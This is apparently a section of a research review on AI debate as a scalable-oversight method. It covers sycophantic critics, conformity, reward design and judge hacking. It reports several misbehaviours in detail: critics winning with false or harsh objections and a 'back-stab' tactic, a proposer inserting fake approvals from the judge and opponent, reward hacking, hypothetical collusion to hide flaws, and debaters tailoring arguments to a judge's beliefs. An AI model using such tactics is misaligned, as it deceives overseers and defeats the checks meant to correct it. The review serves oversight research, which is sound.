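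To link these failures to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each debater echoed the others. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the two measures partly overlap. The rating instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for debaters that changed their answers to match others.

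The researchers then controlled sycophancy directly with eight levels of instruction. At level 1, the "troublemaker" puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. Levels 2 and 3 add respect and diplomacy, which mostly change the tone. Levels 6 and up change the debater's willingness to object, because they put affirming the other debater ahead of accuracy. At level 8, the "peacemaker" must agree even if it has to compromise the facts. Even the troublemaker is only honest, because it isn't told to look for faults.

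| Debaters on CommonsenseQA | No instruction | Worst setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The Qwen pair did worst with two peacemakers, and the mixed pair did best with two troublemakers. Groups of one Llama and two Qwen models did best with a mix of one peacemaker and troublemakers. The widest gap between the best and worst settings was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on the harder MMLU-Pro questions.

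Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two roles because a debater must also be able to accept someone else's right answer. The evidence for any particular mixture is weak. The best settings in the table scored at most about a point higher than no instruction, and the researchers picked them from as many as 81 combinations using the same questions that produced the scores, which favours combinations that did well by chance. The evidence for avoiding groups made up entirely of peacemakers is stronger.

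Changing the judge's instructions in the same way made little difference to accuracy. The debaters' sycophancy ratings rose in later rounds, and Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three. They also say that training may instil habits such as imitating confident peers and avoiding conflict, but they did not test these causes separately.

### Yielding to a majority

A critic on a panel may have to disagree with several models at once. Wu, Li and Li studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), using logic puzzles in which each character always lies, always tells the truth, or may do either. Teams, usually of three models, labelled every character, discussed the characters one at a time, and could revise their labels after each discussion.

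A model that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right label more than 97% of the time. Among models that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.6%. These figures don't measure how often a correct minority wins, because there were three possible labels and the dissenting model may also have been wrong. Still, a critic with the right answer would have had almost no chance of changing Flash-Lite's answer once another model shared that answer. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they were the type of change most strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

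The same study tested deference to confidence in a limited way, by letting the models see each other's confidence scores. This had no significant effect on accuracy. But a score from 1 to 10 is a weak signal compared with a page of confident argument, so a confident proposer may still sway a critic in other ways.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the position of a lone correct voice more directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They showed GPT-4o four peers' answers and controlled how many were right.

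| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer facing three wrong ones raised accuracy by only 8.4 points. The jump came when the correct peers were no longer outnumbered.

Larger models may need less support from dissenters to resist conforming to a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied the number of dissenters among seven peers who otherwise backed a wrong answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time with no dissenter, 29.2% with one, and 3.5% with four. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time with no dissenter, and the rate fell with each dissenter added.

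Models also change their answers for reasons other than conformity. Hao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers without showing it any peers' answers. On questions where five copies of the model had disagreed, it changed 37% of its answers. When it then saw its peers' answers, it switched to one of them in 29.3% of the cases where it had kept its own. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

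An experiment that counts every changed answer as surrender will exaggerate how often critics agree too readily, because some changes are helpful. Making models less likely to switch doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues tried to suppress switching regardless of who was right, they prevented both helpful and harmful switches and detected no gain in accuracy.

### Agreeing without changing its mind

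A model that gives in to others may still hold the information it needs to object. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for that information inside the model. One of their questions asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer, the model must identify Spain, which nobody mentions. The model first answers alone, and then scripted peers all give a wrong answer, such as Rome.

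With three peers, the share of cases in which the model gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into likely words. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original missing link (Spain, in this example) was among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name. The difference was 22 to 24 points for two other models and 3 points for Llama. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. The results still show that agreement in a transcript can hide information that would have supported an objection.

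They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in to the group on 89% of questions, up from 8% when it could see that answer. At least for that model, seeing its first answer made it much less likely to give in. This is a reason to have a critic record its verdict before any discussion, as Elasky and colleagues did, and to keep that verdict in its prompt.

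Both of these conformity studies tested willingness to disagree without varying how politely the peers gave their answers, so their results don't show whether tone has an effect.

### Rewards that make silence safe

A critic can also learn to stay silent because objecting doesn't increase its reward. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics without a judge. A model answered a mathematics question, the critic commented, and the model revised its answer. The critic's reward depended on whether the revised answer was right.

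Critics trained this way became too conservative. They caused fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones, but they barely improved at getting wrong answers fixed. A different reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Critics trained with that reward had the opposite fault. They got more errors fixed but also led the other model to abandon right answers.

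A simplified calculation shows how the reward can produce both results. Let *p* be the critic's estimate that an answer is wrong, *a* the chance that objecting to a wrong answer gets it fixed, and *b* the chance that objecting to a right answer ruins it. Suppose the answer stays the same if the critic doesn't object. If every right final answer earns 1, objecting pays only when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

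With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the critic should stay silent unless it is at least 60% sure of a flaw. If preserving a right answer earns only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2*b* / (*a* + 0.2*b*), or about 23%, even though the critic's knowledge is the same. The numbers are invented, but they show why a critic that depends on someone else to repair the answer may keep quiet about a flaw it has probably found.

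Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for correctly classifying answers as right or wrong, and only then adding a reward for successful revisions. This method requires known answers during training, but a zero-sum debate reward does not. The zero-sum reward also gives the critic credit each time it gets an answer rejected. That incentive can override even a mild prompt, as Kenton and colleagues found when they told a critic to confirm correct solutions.

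### The case for less combat

Rewarding a critic for objecting makes it an opponent, and a weak judge may be unable to tell which side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the two models try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Each model lists the points in dispute, says whose argument is stronger on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reviews the result. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

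The experiment therefore varied whether the models were allowed to concede and what goal they were given. It did not compare polite and rude versions of the same objection.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and one was right. The judges were much weaker and averaged about 20% on these questions without help.

| Models | Two independent cases | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
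|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The researchers also compared judges of different strengths for the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by 2.8 and 3.7 points with stronger ones. The researchers excluded the other pair because its judges did not differ enough in ability.

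A plausible reason for this pattern is that the value of consensus depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose two models settle on the right answer 62% of the time when they try to agree. A judge who would pick the right side in only 49% of debates should accept their consensus, while one who would be right in 70% should hear the debate. The models can also recognise a good point that the judge can't, so letting one of them concede may remove a false claim the judge would otherwise have to assess.

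The drawback is that the judge contributes very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted that agreement in 605 of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the models it was supposed to check.

The models also conceded to arguments that were no better than their own. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves. It switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 50% of its moves and from a right answer to a wrong one in 36%. Kimi K2 switched in only 35% of its moves. Explicitly telling the models to be sycophantic, or to resist sycophancy, changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point on the 126 questions where the researchers tried it.

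The average gain should also be compared with the result of always backing the stronger model. Claude and Kimi were each right on about 65% of the questions, so a judge who did this would have slightly outperformed disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by rebalancing the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that the discussion helped. But on the pair used to compare judges of different strengths, judges who saw two independent cases with no discussion did better on average than those using either protocol.

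Debating models can cooperate without reaching consensus. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of debate on the task of finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers. In competitive debate, each model tried to win. In consensus debate, the models revised their answers toward agreement. In collaborative debate, they admitted each other's good points and added missing evidence, but left their disagreement in the transcript for the judge.

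GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. With Llama 3.1 70B as its partner, the collaborative version scored 83.5, consensus 82.1 and competition 62.1. When a weaker model replaced Llama, collaboration fell to 79.4 and consensus to 76.9, both below GPT-4o-mini alone. Chen and colleagues observed that in consensus debates a strong model often dropped a correct judgment to match a weak partner.

The score is F2, which counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. On a set where half the answers contain errors, a checker that flagged every answer would score 83. The results are good evidence that competition made the judge miss errors, but weaker evidence of whether the collaborative critics could tell sound answers from flawed ones.

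Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive debate in the worst case. They assume that collaborating debaters aim to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible. That is close to assuming the honesty that oversight is meant to secure, and an overseer who doesn't know the truth can't directly reward that honesty.

### Shared errors and collusion

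The objection to relying on consensus is that agreement between two models is only as reliable as the models are independent. If both make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect combination of two models could remove 18 to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the models and the task. The other model therefore shared the remaining 23 to 82%.

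The experiment by Jiang and colleagues could not measure this danger, because it included only questions on which the models had disagreed and one was right. In ordinary use, the overseer would not know which agreements to remove. Suppose a critic shares half of the proposer's errors and, in 40% of the remaining cases, notices the flaw but concedes. The judge then sees an objection to only 30% of flawed answers. Requiring the critic to object would restore the objections it had dropped. It would help less with the shared errors, because the critic would think the answer was right and would not know where the flaw was.

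Collusion is worse, because the critic knows about the flaw and helps conceal it. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models reason in good faith and say that both protocols are vulnerable if the models don't. They warn of "collusive errors" but did not test for them. The two protocols still create different incentives. Training that rewards two models for agreeing gives the full reward to any answer they both accept, right or wrong, whereas under a zero-sum reward the critic gives up a win whenever it covers for the proposer.

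That protection works only if the reward drives the critic's behaviour. Two copies of a model that shared an aim other than the reward, such as getting a hidden weakness into a program, could accept a lower score in one debate to achieve it. The cooperative reward that Elasky and colleagues plan to test could penalise such collusion only where someone already knows the right answer.

An overseer could get some of the benefit of cooperation at lower risk by collecting the critic's verdict first and showing the judge the original objection alongside any later agreement. The judge would then see when a critic had changed its position and could ask why. This would expose some concessions, but not an error that both models made from the start or a flaw that both concealed.

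## Critics that win with false objections

A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer has a reason to object even to correct answers, because a false objection might succeed and silence earns nothing. It will therefore object every time, like the critic in the earlier Bayes example, and the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. But if one style of attack persuades the judge whether or not the answer is correct, the critic does best to use it on every answer and has no need to look for real flaws.

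A judge that noticed a critic was winning with false objections could ignore the critic and rely on its own opinion. But the judge usually stays fixed during debate training, so an attack that works once keeps working.

### Harsh critiques and the back-stab

In a small experiment in 2026, researchers watched a critic learn to do this. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In other runs, the judge was the same model as the debaters. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

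- **Answer key:** the proposer earns its reward by matching the known answer. The researchers expected this to work best.
- **Consultancy:** the judge reads the proposer's solution and no critic replies. They expected this to work worst.
- **Two-turn debate:** the judge reads the solution and one critique.
- **Four-turn debate:** the proposer also answers the critique, and the critic then makes a final statement.

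With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate produced proposer accuracies between those of the other two runs, as the researchers had hoped. With the stronger judge, all four runs gave similar results, probably because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly saying it was incomplete and fell short of a full proof. A critic can make that complaint about nearly any solution, right or wrong, and the researchers scored solutions by their final answers. They called these complaints "spurious critiques".

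In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned a strategy the researchers called a back-stab. In its first critique, it wrote that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in its final statement, which the proposer could not answer.

After the first 50 training steps of the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. A note in the debaters' instructions about seeking the truth did not prevent it. Yet proposer accuracy kept rising in every run.

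The comparison between debate and consultancy is weak evidence. The accuracy curves come from a single random seed and one set of problems, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, because the researchers read the transcripts and saw the same behaviour with both judges.

### How a proposer can learn from a judge that rejects almost everything

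Training depends on which answers get higher rewards than others, and the judge can become much too harsh without changing that ranking. In this experiment, the proposer made eight attempts at each problem, and the training method subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If the critic's attacks lower all eight rewards by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the effect.

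Real attacks won't affect every answer equally, but sound answers may still do better than flawed ones. The figures below are invented for a case where 70% of the proposer's answers are sound.

| Stage | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to attack everything | 90% | 40% | +50 points | 81% |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | +25 points | 50% |
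| Very harsh critic | 5% | 1% | +4 points | 33% |
| Critic that hurts sound answers more | 10% | 20% | −10 points | 31% |

In the second row, the judge is right only half the time, but a sound answer is still six times as likely to win as a flawed one. Arcadia Alignment likewise said of its own experiments that proposer accuracy can rise even if judge accuracy does not, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

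The last two rows have almost the same judge accuracy, but training slowly improves the proposer in one and makes it worse in the other. Anyone monitoring a training run should therefore track the difference between the two acceptance rates, which requires a sample of problems with known answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics for training with an unreliable grader. They call the difference *J*, after a statistic known as Youden's index. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are flawed, then in their simplified model of training

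d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which their training method divides by. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Flawed answers die out when *J* is above zero, stay at the same level when it is zero, and take over when it is below zero. To test this, the researchers added artificial errors to the rewards while training a small model to write Python programs. Its accuracy improved or deteriorated according to the sign of *J*, as predicted.

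A harsh critic still slows training. The share of flawed answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the amount of training, if the judge never rejects a sound answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. In the second case, cutting the remaining flawed answers to a tenth takes ten times as much training instead of about three times.

### When the proposer would stop improving

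Learning stops if the critic wins every debate, because all eight attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, leaving nothing to learn from. It can nearly stop even when the critic loses some debates. If half of the attempts are sound and the judge answers only yes or no, the harsh critic in the table gets all eight rejected on about 20% of problems, and the very harsh critic on about 78%.

It would be worse if the attacks hurt sound answers more than flawed ones. The complaint that a solution isn't a full proof will probably sound more convincing against three correct lines than against two pages of confidently written mistakes. If the judge responds that way, training will favour the longer, wrong answer. The experiment showed no sign of this, but it used problems with short, definite answers. Even a good research plan has gaps, so a critic would find it easier to make one look inadequate.

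Rad and colleagues note that the grader's error rates may drift as the model and the grader change together. If they do, the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment, and the long-run results, which require constant rates, no longer hold. The artificial errors in their experiment did not respond to what the model wrote, whereas a critic can adapt to its opponent. *J* may therefore not stay positive, even if it is positive early in training.

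An average can also hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory's prediction using real software tests that were too lenient, the opposite fault from a harsh judge. Wrong programs did not become more common on average in any of the three model families studied. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in certain tasks. Similarly, a judge facing a critic that raises false objections could train the proposer correctly on most problems but wrongly on a few.

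Rising proposer accuracy also doesn't show that the critic is reliable at inference. If the critic has learned to get almost every answer rejected, a rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Because one model played both roles in the experiment, the training that improved its solutions also taught it to mislead a judge. Nobody tested whether this behavior carried over to other tasks.

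### Two causes and two possible repairs

The researchers blamed the rules of the debate more than the models. The rules rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, but not for being honest. The critic also had a *last-mover advantage* because it spoke last in both versions of the debate, so nobody could answer its final claim. The researchers expected similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks under the same rules.

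One of their suggested repairs is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. But if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has succeeded, the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious, and an honest critic may be deterred from objecting. The penalty works only to the extent that spotting a false objection is easier than judging the original answer. That is plausible when the critic misquotes a line of a program, but less plausible when it objects to a lack of rigour.

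The other suggestion is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so that the critic could not tailor its statement to the proposer's. The critic could still save a new accusation for its final statement, and the proposer would have no chance to answer. Stopping the back-stab completely would also require banning new objections at the end or giving the proposer a last turn. The researchers did not know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

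### Length, jargon and a confident tone

A false objection works only if the judge responds to something other than the truth. Liu and colleagues tested people for four such weaknesses in their detective-story experiment. They took four debates, each about a different story, and rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal to produce 64 manipulated versions. Each participant judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit. The average shift was 8.6 points, and the table gives the estimate for each technique.

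| Manipulation | What it added | Shift toward the manipulated side |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | More words and supporting detail than needed | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Repeated appeals to facts from the opening | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Legal or technical language | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning, such as a false choice | 7.1 points |

Of the four, verbosity came closest to a statistically significant effect by itself, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 22.3 points. The differences between the four are far too small to conclude that verbosity works best.

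The opponent's speeches stayed as they were in the original debates, so nobody pointed out the padding or the fallacies. A live opponent might have reduced the effect. But a critic with the last word doesn't face a reply either, so the experiment is fairly realistic for that situation.

Most people could not tell when one side was using these techniques. They reported biased reasoning in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the untouched ones. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using the techniques. They chose that side less often than everyone else did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit.

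LLM judges also respond to style. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect math solutions without changing the math. All 14 judges tested tended to score these solutions higher. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, raised its scores by up to 4.2%. The effect persisted when the judge compared two solutions side by side. A critic could use the same techniques to attack a correct solution, though these tests did not cover that case.

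Removing emotional language does not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied AI judges of questions about images, using explanations written with 41 different techniques. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained. Their ratings agreed closely with one another but had almost no correlation with how badly the explanations misled the judges. A calm, plausible falsehood could mislead judges as much as a forceful one. It is therefore somewhat unclear why the harsh critiques in the mathematics debates worked. Researchers there suspected the emotional tone but did not test the same objections in neutral language.

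One of Arcadia Alignment's transcripts shows how a specific figure can persuade a judge even when it is false. A program used a wrong formula to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a branching network. Two critics tested it on a network with a centre and two outer points, where the formula gives 6. The first critic also calculated 6, but called the match accidental and insisted that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The second critic falsely claimed that the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

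The true value is 5: one step to the first outer point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other. Both critics had miscalculated, and the one whose error produced a mismatch won. The judge reached the right verdict on the program, but a critic making the same kind of mistake about a sound program might have been just as convincing.

False claims can also damage a critic's credibility. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics not to concede and, to save money, did not let them reason privately before writing. They often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. The loss of credibility helps to restrain a clumsy critic, but a critic trained to win could learn not to withdraw anything.

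### Who speaks last

Debates without a trained critic provide some evidence for the last-mover advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns, and the second could read the first's latest argument before replying. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest, where the gap in skill may have mattered more than the speaking order.

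The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and a final argument that nobody answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Its questions also had no correct answers, so it measured how far speaking order swayed the judge but not how many errors this caused.

Liu and colleagues reported the opposite for human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. Taken at face value, these results mean that a critic facing a human judge would benefit from speaking first.

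That conclusion is doubtful because the speaking order never changed within a story, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories. Participants judged best on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. Among people who explained their reasoning, accuracy was 72% and 66% on those stories, and 51% and 29% on the other two. Either the order made the second pair harder, or that pair contained more misleading clues. Running each story in both orders would show which explanation is right.

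### What the judge already believes

A judge's existing beliefs can make criticism of an answer less persuasive as well as more persuasive. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 people 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants first said how confident they were in each. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

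After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But they ended up 73% accurate with the list and 74% without it, about the same as the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. This is like trusting an answer because a weak critic raised no objection, with the person's own search as the weak critic. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions on the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

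The main study did not include a debate, but a preliminary study with 192 people came closer to one. Participants answered questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was 75% accurate by itself. Those who only chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%. The arguments may have helped people use the model's advice, but people still did no better than the model alone.

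When judges trust the proposer this much, critics find it harder to persuade them, whether their objections are valid or false. False objections are most dangerous when the judge already doubts a true answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* found a difference of this kind, with debate improving accuracy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 points for sceptics, who had started out misjudging the claims.

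Models can also exploit what they know about a judge's beliefs. In the study of moral dilemmas, debaters could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that was designed to conflict with the view they had expressed earlier. They often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely did so without a description. A critic with a fixed role can't change sides, but it can still tailor its objections to the judge by attacking a surprising but correct answer on the points where the judge is already inclined to disagree.

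## Training the critic alongside the proposer

A critic that sways the judge with false objections can still improve the proposer, as long as sound answers win more often than flawed ones. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training a critic alongside the proposer can keep this true over a long training run. Carro and colleagues credit the study with the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting its grader's errors rather than doing better work.

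### One model in two roles

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was supervising a model stronger than itself.

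Both debaters reasoned privately before writing, and the critic saw only the proposer's finished solution. The judge then cast eight votes. The proposer's reward, *r*, was its share of those votes, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

The training method has to compare several attempts at the same turn to learn which outputs work best. About half the time, it sampled several solutions to a problem, each followed by one critique. The rest of the time, it sampled several critiques of a single solution. Both kinds of comparison updated the same model.

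Kenton and colleagues compared this with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the first, ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts replace human ratings, and here the judge voted on the solution alone. In the second, the proposer was rewarded for matching the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what the judge-based methods could achieve. The judge-based runs used the key only to measure progress.

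### Tracking reward hacking

A rising reward can mean that the proposer is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of sound answers the judge accepts, *TN* the flawed answers it rejects, *FP* the flawed answers it accepts, and *FN* the sound answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of sound answers than of flawed ones, so it has the same sign as the *J* that sets the direction of learning.

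Suppose a proposer gets 70 of 100 problems right, both early and late in training. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reward has risen by a third, but the proposer is no better at mathematics. The fall in MCC reveals the problem. MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can detect hacking by either debater.

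Without a critic, roughly speaking, the proposer's reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on unseen problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on true answers, (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two extra points. On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is hard to use.

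The evidence that debate reached a higher peak is weaker than the paper's 99.87% probability implies. The paper warns that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The figure also rests on just three runs without a critic and four with one. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, and only about half of each batch taught the model to write solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the critic.

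### What the proposer learned in each case

Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the other participants by writing comments into its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already reviewed and approved them. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

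One problem describes a boss who puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary who types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. The proposer then added invented remarks to its solution, from an opponent who found no flaws and a judge who praised the logic. The real judge retraced the same steps and accepted 128.

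With a critic, the impersonation did not appear, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic's most effective arguments pointed to skipped steps or unjustified claims. In one debate, the proposer found a lower limit of about 3.62 for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic replied that it could not, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a case involving zero, but the judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection.

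A steady win rate cannot show whether the proposer and critic are still improving, because they may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic clearly improved for about the first quarter of training, and the proposer for about the first 40%. They saw no sign of cycling, in which each side forgets how to beat tactics it could once beat.

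### Keeping the critic from overpowering the judge

The researchers got these results only after limiting the critic. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the study that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic also had the easier role, because it could read the solution and adapt its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any attack.

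The solution was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. The three limits gave similar results. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, so it reduced the critic's persuasive skill much more than its ability to find flaws. But while a hundred words are enough to name a misapplied formula, they may not be enough to explain an error that only becomes clear after several dependent steps. A proposer could learn to make errors of this kind without penalty.

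Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrain it. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice from its win rate, but one that is slightly too persuasive is harder to detect without known answers. For a task without known answers, the developer would have to choose the limit on the critic using a similar task that has them, and hope that the same limit works.

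Some of the critic's bad behaviour didn't trouble the team, partly because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, so a critic that lies can still be doing its job. But they concede that their critics fell short of this ideal, because the critiques mixed real objections with words in capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error.

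### Instructions that the reward overrode

The critic's incentives affected its behavior more than its instructions did. One prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution, and to point the judge to the weakest part if it found no error. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. It rarely conceded and often quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

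Kenton and colleagues then instructed the debaters to mislead, telling the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in the solution. Later, both with and without a critic, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the normal prompt, probably because a correct solution was usually the easier way to win.

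The critic's misleading prompt instructed it to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Training against a weakened judge did not make this critic honest. It kept inventing arithmetic errors, the judge kept accepting them, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate than with a normal critic. This is expected, because training discourages defending wrong answers, which loses votes, but rewards a successful attack on a right answer as much as any other win. The proposer still became about as accurate as it did against a critic with normal instructions.

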